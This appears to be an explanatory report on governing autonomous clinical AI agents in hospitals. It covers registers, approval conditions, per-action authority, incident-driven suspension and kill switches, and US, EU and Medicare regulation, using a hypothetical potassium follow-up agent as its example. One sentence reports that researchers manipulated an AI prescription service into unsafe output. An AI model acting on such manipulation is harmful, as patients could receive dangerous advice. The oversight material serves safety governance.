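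The approval process can fail because staff don't request approval. The Imprivata survey found that staff at many organisations already bypass it sometimes, and Epic's Agent Factory will make it easier for departments to build their own agents. Long reviews, such as a committee taking eight months to consider an agent that sorts tickets, give staff a reason to avoid the process.

Two clinics may also ask for nearly the same agent. Prakash and colleagues call the result "agent sprawl", and propose a single register of every agent in the organisation. Each entry would list the agent's owner, capabilities and clinical scope of practice, and the person or unit liable for it. If the kidney clinic already has an agent that follows up high potassium results, anyone searching the register should find it before two agents order the same blood test.

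That works only if departments describe their agents in comparable terms, because a "lab follow-up assistant" and a "spironolactone safety agent" could do the same job. A register also can't list agents that nobody declares. The hospital can largely solve this by refusing to issue an account or access token to any agent without an entry. Each entry should name a post rather than a person as the agent's owner, so that the agent still has an owner when someone changes jobs.

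### The AMA's four questions

The AMA framework starts from the principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Kallur summarises its four questions:

1. **Function.** What clinical function does the AI perform, for which patients and in what setting?
2. **Evidence and risk.** What shows that it can perform this function, and what happens if it fails?
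3. **Authority and oversight.** What may it do, under what conditions, and with what supervision?
4. **Accountability.** Who is responsible for its risks and outcomes?

The potassium agent monitors test results, triages patients by deciding whose test is urgent, and recommends changes to treatment. If the committee classifies the whole agent as a "monitoring tool", it reviews the agent's recommendation about a heart drug as lightly as its search for new results.

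The AMA wants hospitals to review the evidence for an agent's performance, safety, clinical benefit and uncertainty, and how well that evidence fits their own patients, with more rigour where failure would do more harm. A vendor's figures from healthy adults would be a poor guide to how the agent performs for patients with heart failure and poor kidney function. *Clinical Domain*, a chapter in the same online guide as *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, says hospitals commonly deploy tools based on vendor-reported accuracy, which then doesn't hold locally. The hospital could test the agent on several hundred of its own old potassium results, including some from damaged samples, and compare the agent's choices with those of two clinicians.

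The AMA's principle doesn't specify how well an agent must perform. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, suggests a standard in a non-binding roadmap from November 2026. According to National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap*, the standard is "better than today", which takes account of the flaws in existing care. That standard is reasonable for a clinic that now loses track of one abnormal result in ten. But an agent can improve care on average and still worsen it for a particular group, such as patients who don't read English, so the committee should also ask for results by group.

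The AMA would assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. With the damaged sample, the vendor controls the model and the hospital decided which laboratory fields the harness fetches. The doctor who approved the pause in spironolactone saw neither the comment nor any sign that it was missing. Under this rule, most of the responsibility should fall on the hospital and the vendor, even though the doctor's name is on the order. The rule suits the AMA, which has lobbied against new liability for physicians who use AI. It is still sensible, because the hospital and the vendor are the ones who could have fixed the problem. The framework isn't legally binding, though, so a court doesn't have to follow it.

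### Why a blood test and a drug need different authority

The third question has a different answer for each thing the agent does:

| Action | If the agent is wrong | Can staff undo it? | Authority at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a repeat test | A needless trip and a needle | Yes, until someone draws the blood | Acts alone, up to a daily limit |
| Book a visit | A wasted appointment | Yes | Acts alone |
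| Message the patient | She may worry, or stop a drug herself | No, once she has read it | Sends approved wording alone; anything else needs a signature |
| Store a note | The error may return as evidence | Only if someone knows the note exists | Acts alone, with the note marked as unconfirmed |
| Stop spironolactone | Her heart failure may get worse | She can restart it, but may already have been harmed | Proposes only; a doctor decides |

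Suppose an agent is wrong 5% of the time, whichever action it takes. If it orders a repeat blood test for each of 200 results a day, ten patients are tested needlessly. If it could stop spironolactone, a heart drug, in the 40 of those patients who take it, two a day would lose the drug wrongly. The hospital might accept the ten needless tests but should not accept the two wrongly stopped drugs, even though the agent is equally accurate in both cases.

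A signature also has a cost, because patients wait for it. If the agent errs in a fraction e of cases, a reviewer catches a fraction c of the errors, each error does harm H, and waiting does an average harm D per case, then a signature is worth requiring when:

ecH > D

In this example, a needless blood test counts as 1 unit of harm and wrongly stopping a heart drug counts as 100. If 5% of the agent's orders are wrong and reviewers catch half of those errors, requiring a signature prevents an average of 0.025 units of harm per test and 2.5 units per drug stopped. Waiting for the signature is assumed to cause an average of 0.1 units of harm, because a few of the high readings that prompt these orders are real and dangerous. Requiring a signature for the test therefore causes four times as much harm as it prevents, while requiring one for the drug prevents 25 times as much harm as it causes.

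These numbers are invented, and clinicians would argue about them, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the figure of 100. Even if wrongly stopping the drug were only five times as bad as a needless test, stopping the drug would need a signature and the test would not. The conclusion depends more on D, the harm from waiting. In a clinic where a doctor signs within ten minutes, D is close to zero and requiring a signature for the test does little harm. Over a weekend, D could be much larger.

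The formula leaves out how long an error goes unnoticed. Restarting spironolactone takes one phone call, but if nobody notices for two months that it was stopped by mistake, the patient may already have been in hospital with fluid on her lungs. So the committee should ask how staff would find out about an error, as well as whether they could reverse it.

### Autonomy levels

Several proposals rank agents by level of autonomy. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* sets out a spectrum from advisory to fully agentic and specifies the oversight for each level, such as a person approving each action or reading the logs afterwards. According to the guide, risk doesn't rise steadily along the spectrum. For example, an agent that submits prior authorisations is classed as "administrative", but it interprets clinical data and commits the hospital to a position without a clinician reviewing the case.

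It's better to set permissions by giving each action its own level, as in the table, than by giving the whole agent one. The potassium agent would book blood tests on its own but only advise on drugs. With a single level, the hospital would have to either make doctors sign for every booking or let the agent change treatment. A single level is still useful shorthand for a board or a vendor.

Prakash and colleagues use levels to rate the maturity of the hospital instead. At Level 1, departments run isolated agents. At Level 2, the hospital has managed identities, shared access controls and logs. By Level 4, a central system coordinates the agents and resolves conflicts between them. A committee could use both scales together to identify agents that act alone in a Level 1 hospital. That combination is worrying because, when such an agent goes wrong, staff may not know who owns it or have a log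 to consult.

### Decisions reserved for people

*Beyond the Exam* proposes "ethical redlines", areas of clinical decision-making that must remain under human authority however capable AI proves to be. It argues that tests show only whether a system can perform like a physician, and that a hospital also needs to know whether the system can be held accountable like one. The paper recommends setting these redlines before autonomous clinical AI becomes widespread.

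Daniel Barchi, CommonSpirit's chief information officer, says that for autonomous diagnosis or action, a clinician will always stand between an AI tool and a patient. The AMA's August framework with the Digital Medicine Society makes physicians responsible for defining which tasks they must keep, TechTarget reports, though it does not aim to preserve every task they perform today. The October framework, in which the AMA also took part, instead lets authority and oversight change with evidence, performance, risk and the technology itself.

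These positions conflict if an agent becomes clearly better than doctors at a reserved task. Emanuel and colleagues think this will happen soon, and if they are right, a permanent redline would harm patients for the sake of a principle. The accountability argument doesn't fully refute their view, because a hospital can be accountable for an agent's drug changes, as it is for its laboratory machines, without a person approving each one. But without that person, the patient loses someone who knows her case and can be asked to explain the decision.

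The case against relying only on evidence is that hospitals could give away authority in small steps. An agent that handles tests well might be allowed to adjust potassium supplements, then a diuretic, then spironolactone. Each extension looks minor, and the data for each mostly cover common errors rather than rare, fatal ones. With a fixed list, someone at least has to argue openly for the change.

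Much of the disagreement goes away once the hospital writes down why each decision is on the list. Stopping spironolactone is there because nobody has shown that an agent does it safely, and the hospital could remove it if a good trial showed that one does. But whether a frail woman should accept a greater risk of dangerously high potassium in order to breathe more easily depends on what she wants. That means it isn't really the doctor's decision, and better diagnostic scores would not be a reason to give it to an agent.

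### Approval with conditions

Liao and Blumenthal-Barby want the approving body to have ethical, clinical and technical expertise, and the authority to approve agents, set conditions, and suspend or withdraw approval. They don't want it to be an add-on to an existing IT committee. They report that only 18% of health systems have an enterprise-wide AI governance strategy, but they don't name the survey, so it is hard to judge how many hospitals the figure covers or what counted as a strategy. The figure also doesn't measure committee oversight, which can be strict without a written strategy or weak despite one.

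The direction is plausible, since Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems* reported in 2025 that most organisations were using AI while relatively few had well-developed governance. The Imprivata survey from September 2026 is newer, but it covered how much control leaders thought they had over agents and doesn't show how many hospitals have a body that can switch one off.

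CommonSpirit's committee is closest to what the editorial describes. It has rejected 17 proposed uses, and the health system has 260 active AI tools. If those were all of its decisions, it turned down about 6%. Such a low rate could mean that weak proposals never reach the committee, or that the committee is lenient. The number of tools it approved with conditions, or later suspended, would be more informative.

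Intermountain's approach doesn't fit the editorial's model, but it has the advantage that the people who review a clinical agent know the clinic. It works less well for agents whose tasks fall under more than one committee. The potassium agent, for example, orders tests, fills appointment slots and messages patients, so someone has to review it alongside the scheduling and messaging agents that another committee approved.

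The committee at UMass Memorial Health includes clinicians, IT staff, lawyers, risk managers, ethicists and health equity staff, according to Cheney. The list is broad but includes no patients. A patient might be the first to ask what happens to people who never open the portal where the agent's messages arrive.

For the potassium agent, sensible conditions might be:

- the heart failure clinic only, and no dialysis patients;
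- no more than 40 repeat tests a day, with further cases going to a nurse;
- message wording that the clinic has approved in advance;
- no change of model, instructions or tools without a new test on the old cases;
- approval that expires after six months.

The expiry date is probably the most useful of these, because without it the agent keeps its authority if a busy committee forgets about it. The harness should also enforce the date. But the hospital then has to assign someone to take over the work if the approval lapses, or the clinic will go back to missing results on a Sunday night.

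### The contract

Liao and Blumenthal-Barby say hospitals should treat procurement as "an ethical act". At a minimum, they want contracts to include transparency provisions, audit rights, duties to report incidents, and a clear division of liability between vendor and hospital.

They worry that buying has become too fast, and report, again without naming a source, that health systems cut the average AI buying cycle from 8.0 months to 6.6. That drop of about 18% doesn't show that anyone skipped a review. The average would also fall if hospitals bought more simple tools or reused contracts from earlier purchases. Intermountain aims to get from idea to decision in 30 days, but that is only part of a purchase, so the figures aren't comparable. A month is plenty for a ticket sorter. It would be long enough to test the potassium agent on old cases, but not to see how patients respond.

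Audit rights are of little use unless they are specific. For the potassium agent, the hospital needs the full log of tool calls, a copy of the agent's stored notes and the exact model version used for each action. It needs notice before the vendor changes the model, and time to test the new one while the old one keeps running. It should also be told about serious incidents at the vendor's other customers, because its own agent may have the same fault. The hospital must also be able to cut off the agent's access without contacting the vendor.

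The AMA has called for insurers to disclose the clinical logic and data sources behind AI decisions to deny care, and for regular audits of the tools. Hospitals could demand the same disclosures and audits from the companies that sell them agents.

A hospital can get such terms if it is willing to walk away. When CommonSpirit renegotiated the contract for its AI note-taker, the vendor couldn't meet its requirements on the use of patient data, and Barchi said the health system dropped the vendor. But CommonSpirit has 150 hospitals, which gives it a lot of bargaining power. A rural hospital that makes the same demand may receive the standard contract again.

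Saad Bashir of Amigo AI, which sells a platform for building clinical agents, suggested questions for the AHA panel's audience to ask before expanding a tool's autonomy. Two particularly useful ones are whether anyone validated the tool on the hospital's own patients, and whether it improves from those patients or from a shared general model. The answer to the second shows whether the agent's behaviour will change for reasons unrelated to the hospital.

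If the hospital builds the potassium agent itself in Agent Factory, it loses much of this protection. A contract with Epic can cover the platform and the model, but the hospital wrote the instructions and chose the tools, so it has nobody to sue for leaving out the laboratory comment.

### Launch and training

The safest way to launch is to run the agent silently first. It receives real results and records what it would do, but the harness sends nothing. At 200 results a day, two weeks would produce 2,800 cases. Staff could check every proposal about a drug and a sample of the rest. The agent could then start work in one clinic before the others. Silent running can't show how patients react to messages, since they don't receive any.

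WellSpan Health, a system of nine hospitals that mainly serves rural and small communities, describes a cautious way to use an agent without a clinician on the line. Its voice agent, ANNA, handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month, but only for outreach about overdue care and for safety monitoring. The AHA reports that a person reviews every interaction before the agent is given more autonomy. At two minutes a call, reviewing 140,000 calls would take about 4,700 hours a month, the work of roughly 29 full-time staff. So either WellSpan has a large review team or it reviews every call only when it introduces something new, which would still be a good policy.

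Liao and Blumenthal-Barby want medical boards, nursing boards and specialty societies to set AI competency requirements for their members. This would give clinicians some shared knowledge, but there is little evidence that general training protects patients. All the doctors in the Lahore trial had taken a 20-hour course, and those who received flawed advice still scored much lower. A half-hour session on the potassium agent might do more. The clinic's staff need to know that it acts on tests but not on drugs, which parts of the chart it doesn't read, and how to stop it.

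Competence requirements can also shift blame onto clinicians. If a doctor is certified as understanding AI, a hospital may find it easier to hold her responsible for an error she could not have detected. Training makes sense for risks that clinicians can do something about.

### Monitoring and re-review

After launch, the clinic that owns the agent should monitor it day to day, and the committee should decide whether it keeps its authority. The AMA wants hospitals to frequently revisit the questions about evidence and authority.

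To re-review all 260 of its tools once a year, CommonSpirit would have to review five a week. If all 25 committee members spent half an hour on each tool, that would take more than 60 hours of staff time a week. A hospital therefore needs to sort its tools and give a full review to those that act on patients without a signature. A drafting tool might need only a short check by its owner, unless its model or its use changes.

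Allen told the AHA's audience about a mistake by a summarising tool at Intermountain. A nurse had noted that housekeepers were getting a room ready for its next occupant, and the tool wrote that staff had "cleaned the patient". A colleague who read this might skip a wash that the patient needed. An error rate based on a few hundred summaries might miss this kind of mistake, because the sample might not contain one. To catch it, someone had to read the summary and know what the note said.

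CommonSpirit's dashboard also displays a count of last year's deaths in the car parks of North American hospitals, which was 120. Barchi uses it to argue that health care is full of risks and that AI isn't uniquely dangerous. That's a fair warning against panic, but the figure can't show that 260 AI tools are safe, particularly when no hospital has a comparable count of deaths from AI.

### An incident and a suspension

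Suppose that in the agent's third month a nurse notices four patients who paused spironolactone in the same week, and whose repeat tests were all normal. All four samples came from one clinic, on one courier's route. Liao and Blumenthal-Barby want hospitals to write incident plans before deployment, and a plan for this case might go as follows:

1. The nurse calls a number that someone answers at any hour.
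2. The manager on duty removes the agent's permission to propose drug changes, without waiting for the committee.
3. IT staff save the logs, the stored notes and the version of the model, so that investigators can rerun the case.
4. The clinic uses the logs to find every patient whose drug was paused on the agent's proposal, and a clinician calls them.
5. The hospital tells the vendor, and the committee decides whether to restore, narrow or withdraw the agent's authority.

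The manager can withdraw some of the agent's permissions and leave the rest in place. The agent's repeat tests revealed the error, so stopping them would make matters worse. A hospital that can only turn an agent fully on or off will hesitate to act on a suspicion, whereas removing one permission for a few days causes little disruption.

Prakash and colleagues also propose automatic shutdown triggers, which would work at night. For example, the harness might suspend an agent that proposes pausing the same drug in ten patients within an hour. Triggers will sometimes fire when the agent has done nothing wrong, such as when a backlog of results arrives at once, and patients will then wait. A trigger should therefore also hand the agent's cases to a person.

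Somebody also has to do the agent's work while it is suspended, which could take more than thirteen hours of nursing time a day. If the hospital has cut the nursing posts needed for this, the committee has the authority to suspend the agent but can't use it in practice. A suspension plan should name the staff who would take over, and the hospital should occasionally practise the plan for a day.

The nurse's report matters most, but she may be reluctant to make it because the doctor who signed the four pauses is a colleague and the error looks like his. Liao and Blumenthal-Barby therefore ask for channels through which clinicians can report AI failures without professional penalty. Without such channels, the hospital may hear nothing, or it may record four separate lapses of judgement by the doctor and never examine the agent.

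If the cause is the missing laboratory comment, the fix is simple, but the agent should regain its authority to propose drug changes only after it passes the old cases again, along with more cases involving damaged samples. If the committee withdraws the agent for good, someone has to cancel its credentials, delete or archive its notes, and check the tests and bookings it left behind.

### Toolkits and accreditation

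Hospitals can follow an eight-step toolkit that the AMA published with the consultancy Manatt Health in 2025. It includes worksheets, sample forms and example policies. The steps run from making an executive accountable and forming a working group, through policies and vendor evaluation, to monitoring and preparing the organisation. The toolkit is more practical than the October framework, and a hospital with no process should probably start with it.

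But the toolkit was made for AI in general. Its minimum policy, according to Fierce Healthcare, should state the permitted uses, such as drafting marketing materials and messages to patients, and the prohibited ones, such as entering patients' health information into public AI tools. It should also cover transparency, how long to keep information, and training for everyone who uses AI. A hospital could adopt all of this and still have no rule on whether an agent may order a blood test. The October framework covers this in its question about authority, so the two work best together.

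The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, issued guidance in September 2025. It covers similar topics to the toolkit, and adds voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events so that hospitals can learn from each other's failures. This could help a great deal with rare errors, because fifty hospitals that use the same agent and pool their reviews could detect a change in about ten days that would take one hospital 16 months. The Joint Commission also has more leverage than the AMA because hospitals care about accreditation, although neither organisation's guidance is compulsory for now.

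### Whether any of this reduces harm

None of these proposals comes with evidence that hospitals which follow it harm fewer patients. The executives describe what their committees do, but the 17 rejected uses can't be counted as prevented injuries, and some of the rejected tools might have helped people.

The most encouraging example in *Clinical Domain* is a platform at Cleveland Clinic that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across more than 760,000 patient encounters, it identified 46% more cases than older tools and produced a tenth as many false alerts. The chapter says these results required rigorous local validation before deployment and sustained monitoring afterwards. That may well be true, but comparing the platform with older tools doesn't show how it would have done with less oversight. These figures also don't measure whether more patients survived.

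Prakash and colleagues compared types of governance, but only in their simulation of small, medium and large organisations. Their full framework did better than a register alone or a light version of a general risk framework, but organisations that used it reached Level 2 maturity within six simulated months in only 18–21% of runs. When adoption stalled, about 80% of the benefit disappeared. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, though the last one is plausible because a register soon goes out of date if nobody updates it.

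It wouldn't be hard for a large health system to get real evidence on expiry dates and full re-review. It could introduce them at a few of its hospitals at a time, in random order, and compare wrong orders, missed results and delays before and after. It should count delays because governance can also do harm. Barchi said he wished CommonSpirit's tool for spotting victims of human trafficking in emergency departments could be scaled up faster.

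In the meantime, giving each agent an owner, an expiry date and a way to switch it off doesn't need a trial, because these measures cost almost nothing and have obvious uses. A 25-member committee is expensive, and hospitals should want better evidence before they copy it.

### What a small hospital can afford

The numbers are less favorable for a small hospital. Suppose it gets 15 abnormal potassium results a day, and a nurse can follow up each one in four minutes, or all of them in an hour. Checking all the agent's cases at five minutes each would take an hour and a quarter, so the agent would take up more staff time than it saved until the hospital cut back on checking. At 15 cases a day, it would also take over two months to collect enough reviews to notice that a 1% error rate had doubled.

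Such a hospital may be better off not having this agent yet. It could get more from one that handles appointment reminders, where errors do little harm and staff notice them quickly. Kasey Paulus, WellSpan's chief operating officer, advises community health systems to start with quick, visible wins and to learn governance on low-risk uses before complex ones. WellSpan began five years ago with one imaging tool and now has 21 AI tools. But it can spread the cost of oversight across nine hospitals, which a single rural hospital can't do.

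Several small hospitals could share a committee, a set of test cases and a lawyer to negotiate with vendors. Each hospital would still have to check the agent on some of its own patients, because each has its own laboratory and courier. Each would also need a local person who can suspend the agent at night. The shared committee could do most of the remaining work, including reading vendors' updates, which no hospital of that size has the staff to do alone.

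CMS may make the decision more urgent, because its roadmap envisages payments that reward providers for using clinical AI to deliver better and cheaper care, starting with low-risk uses. If CMS introduces these payments, a hospital with thin margins will have a strong reason to buy agents, but nobody will pay it separately to run a register. The hospital could protect itself by adding the cost of review hours to the agent's price when comparing it with the cost of another nurse.

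## What regulators require and who is liable

A hospital committee must stay within the law when it decides what an agent may do. In the United States, if the agent's software counts as a medical device, the maker often needs FDA authorisation before selling it. Otherwise, the hospital's own checks may be the only ones.

### The FDA's dividing line

In 2016 Congress removed some software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency interprets that exemption. Software that supports clinicians' decisions is exempt if it meets all four of these criteria:

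1. It doesn't analyse a medical image, a raw signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results, symptoms and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

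The guidance isn't binding, but companies can use it to predict which products the FDA will pursue. In one of its examples, software that converts a blood sample's electrical response into a potassium level fails the first criterion, while a potassium level already in the patient record counts as ordinary medical information. The potassium agent reads finished results, so it should pass the first two criteria. That could change in intensive care, because the FDA treats repeated readings over a short period, such as a heart-damage marker measured over 24 hours, as a pattern.

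The fourth criterion is harder for an agent to meet. The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's inputs and how the software was tested, and that the output flag missing or corrupted data. If the potassium agent never fetches the comment about the damaged sample and its proposal doesn't mention the gap, the doctor can't properly review the basis for the proposal. Developers may also struggle to describe a model they didn't build. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that many generative devices rely on another company's model and that little is known about its training data.

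But this criterion only requires that the software enable a doctor to review the basis for its proposals, and a doctor with 45 seconds per proposal may never do so. The FDA cites automation bias as a reason for the criterion and says some developers may need to run usability tests. Still, a vendor doesn't have to show how many errors reviewers catch in a working clinic, so an agent could escape regulation even if doctors hardly review its proposals.

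### Recommending, queuing and acting

The FDA applies the test to each function of a product separately, so one agent can be partly a device and partly not.

| What the potassium agent does | Likely status | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Lists options for the doctor, such as a repeat test or a lower dose | Exempt, if the doctor has the time and information to review them | How urgent a high potassium has to be before the exemption fails |
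| Proposes only a pause in spironolactone | A device, but the FDA won't enforce the rules if no other option is clinically appropriate | Whether a reading of 5.9 leaves only one option |
| Queues an order for signature | Unclear | Whether a ready-made order is still a recommendation |
| Orders the repeat test itself | Outside the exemption, and probably a device | What evidence the FDA would require |
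| Advises the patient directly | A device, because she isn't a health professional | Whether the FDA would enforce the rules for a low-risk message |
| Books a visit | Exempt as administrative support | Very little |

Software is clearly exempt from device regulation if it flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, or if it interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and recommends several options for intravenous fluids. But software that estimates the risk of digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote is clearly a device, because it directs treatment in an emergency. An alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis is also a device.

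The potassium agent's proposal falls between these examples. A doctor who sees a reading of 5.9 could repeat the test first, halve the dose, or prescribe a drug that removes potassium, so pausing spironolactone probably isn't the only appropriate option. A vendor that wanted to stay exempt could have the agent list all of these options. That might also improve review, since the doctor would have to choose rather than just agree.

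The FDA has changed how it treats urgency. According to National Law Review, the first version of the guidance, issued on 6 January, removed most of the language that automatically excluded urgent decisions under the third criterion but left it in at least one place. The FDA corrected this on 29 January. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a March slide deck by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), confirms that urgency now counts under the fourth criterion. In practice little changes, because urgent software still loses the exemption. The FDA's examples treat a prediction about the next 24 hours as too urgent, but it is unclear whether a repeat potassium test due tomorrow would be too.

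The FDA gives no direct example of a queued order. It exempts sets of standard orders that a clinician can choose from, and a queued order does nothing to the patient until someone signs it. But a completed order that needs only one button press comes close to directing the doctor's judgement, and the FDA considers the level of automation. The safest reading is that a queued order is exempt only if the doctor can see the alternatives and the evidence on the same screen.

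The exemption can't apply to an agent that orders the test itself, because it makes no recommendation for anyone to review. Even without the exemption, software is a device only if it is intended for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, but following up an abnormal potassium result very probably is a medical purpose.

A hospital would have trouble finding an authorised agent of this kind. After the FDA's August discussion paper, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Companies whose agents already phone patients presumably think that the rules don't cover those calls or that the FDA won't enforce them.

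### What the FDA may do next

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper ranks these devices by how independently they act and by how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), prescribing a drug or starting a set of clinical orders is at the fully autonomous end of the independence scale. The potassium agent's repeat test would therefore rank high for independence but low for harm, while an agent that stopped spironolactone by itself would rank high for both.

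The FDA is also considering whether to evaluate these devices in roughly the way hospitals evaluate clinicians. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that developers would first test a device's knowledge, communication and safety, and, for agents, whether they can safely plan and carry out several steps. Developers would then confirm the device's performance in clinical conditions. Tests on old cases or a silent trial might be enough for some devices, while others would need a randomised study.

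An assessment modelled on medical training suits agents better than a test of fixed inputs and outputs, because nobody can test every sequence of actions. But a doctor who passes an exam in kidney medicine has usually also learned to notice a damaged blood sample. An agent's skills can be much more uneven, so it might pass the same exam without being able to do this. The assessment could therefore miss mistakes that few trained doctors would make.

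The FDA might accept more uncertainty before an agent is sold in return for more monitoring afterwards. That is reasonable for common errors, which a hospital can detect within weeks. It is much riskier for rare, fatal ones, unless the FDA requires many hospitals to pool their results.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a regulatory consultancy, notes that the FDA's paper proposes no policy changes and doesn't address whether its ideas fit the agency's existing legal powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. The FDA regulates products and US states license doctors, and an agent that treats patients somewhat resembles both a product and a doctor.

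In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports ranking devices by how independently they act and how much harm they could cause, but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. It also wants the FDA not to regulate software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. The agency aims to publish draft guidance on generative AI in the fiscal year that ends in September 2027, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). Final guidance would come later, so hospitals will probably have to make their first decisions about these agents without it.

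### Approving changes in advance

The FDA already has a way to deal with devices that change. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

For the potassium agent, a plan could easily cover a new reference range or an extra laboratory field. It could also let the vendor replace the underlying model if the new one passes a fixed set of old cases. But even if the new model makes no serious errors on 500 cases, its true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 0.6%, or more than one a day at 200 results a day. How well such a plan works depends on the number and variety of its test cases.

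Other changes are hard to fit into such a plan. Nobody can list in advance what an agent will store in its memory, and a hospital may edit the agent's instructions without telling the manufacturer. Yang and colleagues see the same difficulty with software layers that each hospital sets up differently. The manufacturer could freeze the model, the instructions and the tools, and limit what the agent may remember. This would make the agent less flexible, but the FDA would know what it had authorised. Such plans apply only to devices, so the vendor of an exempt agent needs no permission to change it.

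### Utah and the heart failure programme

Utah is testing AI that makes a decision normally reserved for clinicians. The company Doctronic gained authority for its AI to renew prescriptions independently under a pilot with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, according to *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution submitted to a section of the American Medical Association. Utah can relax its own rules on who may prescribe for such a pilot, but it can't waive federal device law.

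Limiting the AI to renewals is an important safeguard, because a clinician has already chosen the drug. But some renewals still require checks. Before renewing spironolactone, a careful doctor would want recent potassium and kidney tests, since a dose that was safe last year may be dangerous now. The emergency physician Hashem Zikry writes in the Los Angeles Times that outside researchers have manipulated an AI prescription service into giving unsafe output.

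To judge the pilot, other states would need to know how many of the AI's renewals an independent doctor would have refused and how many patients would otherwise have gone without their drugs. They could not work out either figure from a count of completed renewals.

Tyroch's resolution would have the AMA draft model legislation declaring that AI won't replace physicians in prescribing or managing care. It cites two opposing proposals: a model law for an autonomous AI provider from the Cicero Institute, a Texas policy organisation, and a bill in Congress to explore letting FDA-approved AI prescribe drugs.

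The federal government has a more ambitious plan than Utah's. Zikry reports that the government was asking companies to propose AI that would independently manage heart failure events. The reasons he gives are that only 1% of patients receive the recommended combination of drugs and more than half die within five years. An agent that managed the potassium patient's heart failure would have to decide for itself when to stop and restart her spironolactone.

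The 1% figure shows how much room there is for improvement, but an agent may not be able to achieve all of it, because some patients can't take all the drugs due to low blood pressure, poor kidney function or high potassium, and others can't afford them. The FDA already classes software that predicts hospital stays for heart failure as a device, so an agent that treats the disease would almost certainly need authorisation. The request for proposals shows what the government wants to build, but gives no evidence about whether such an agent is safe.

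### When the alternative is no care

States disagree about how much AI should be allowed to do in medicine. According to Zikry, New York legislators introduced a bill in 2026 that compares clinical AI to a person practising medicine without a licence and could make even basic medical guidance from AI illegal. California requires patients to be told when AI is involved. Utah, Arizona and Texas are making AI easier to deploy.

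Zikry objects to New York's approach because many Americans don't have a doctor to ask. He writes that they are choosing "between AI and nothing", and describes patients who run out of essential drugs and a man with diabetes who can't see a specialist for months. Zikry discloses that he is also the medical director for research and policy at Counsel Health, a company that uses AI to provide care. His employer would benefit from looser state laws, but his experience in emergency departments is still relevant.

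Comparing AI with no care is fair for some patients, but it doesn't show that AI is better than nothing. Someone with chest pain who might otherwise have called an ambulance may wait at home if a chatbot falsely reassures her. An opinion piece in The Progressive cites a 2026 study in which a language model underestimated the urgency of 52% of medical emergencies in a structured test. The argument is more convincing for repeat prescriptions of low-risk drugs than for new symptoms.

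It also applies less directly to hospitals. The potassium agent's patient has a doctor, but if the clinic would otherwise miss her result until Monday, the agent is her only help over the weekend. An outright ban on clinical AI would take away that help, but a law could keep most of the benefit by letting the agent order a repeat test and requiring a clinician for changes to her drugs.

Zikry supports regulation that would require independent evidence of safety before deployment, mandate security testing, set a national minimum standard that states could exceed, and provide a clear way to hold someone accountable for harm. The piece in *The Progressive* calls for much the same from federal agencies, along with shared incident reporting and one set of risk levels for all health AI. New York's legislators might accept many of these conditions, so the main disagreement is about what should happen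 until the evidence of safety exists.

### Medicare's payment proposals

Payment may influence hospitals more than any of these bills. National Law Review describes a proposed Medicare rule for 2027 that would create a temporary payment category, called Software as a Medical Service, for clinical AI in outpatient care. The government took comments on the proposal until 31 August 2026.

The AMA, which maintains the billing codes that American health care uses, has separately proposed codes that would let hospitals seek payment for some analyses that an algorithm produces without a physician's involvement. A code would not be evidence of safety, because a tool could qualify for one and still lack the FDA clearance it needs. The proposal is also in some tension with the policy the AMA adopted in June that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously.

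Nursing organisations object that hospitals could bill for an algorithm but still not for a nurse's work, which is included in the room charge. An analysis of one large academic hospital found 158,475 billable items, none of them for inpatient nursing. Suppose an insurer paid $10 for each potassium result that an agent interpreted. At 200 results a day, the agent would bring in $2,000 a day, while the nurse who phoned the patients and caught the agent's mistakes would appear in the accounts only as a cost. A hospital that needed to save money would then be tempted to cut the nurse's job, even though the nurse makes the agent safe.

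Paying for each analysis would also reward hospitals for running more of them. It would be better to pay for an outcome, such as a repeat test completed within three days, and to include the cost of review in the price.

### The European Union and Britain

The EU's device law has no exemption like the American one for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Software that a company intends to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a device, and most such products need an assessment by an outside body before sale. The potassium agent would probably fall under this law because it proposes pausing spironolactone, even if a doctor signed off every time.

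The EU AI Act adds further duties for high-risk AI. This category generally includes AI that is a medical device, or part of one, that needs an outside assessment. It also includes some other listed uses, such as emergency triage. Providers must design these systems for human oversight, manage the quality of their data and make sure the systems keep logs. Hospitals that use them must assign competent people to oversee them.

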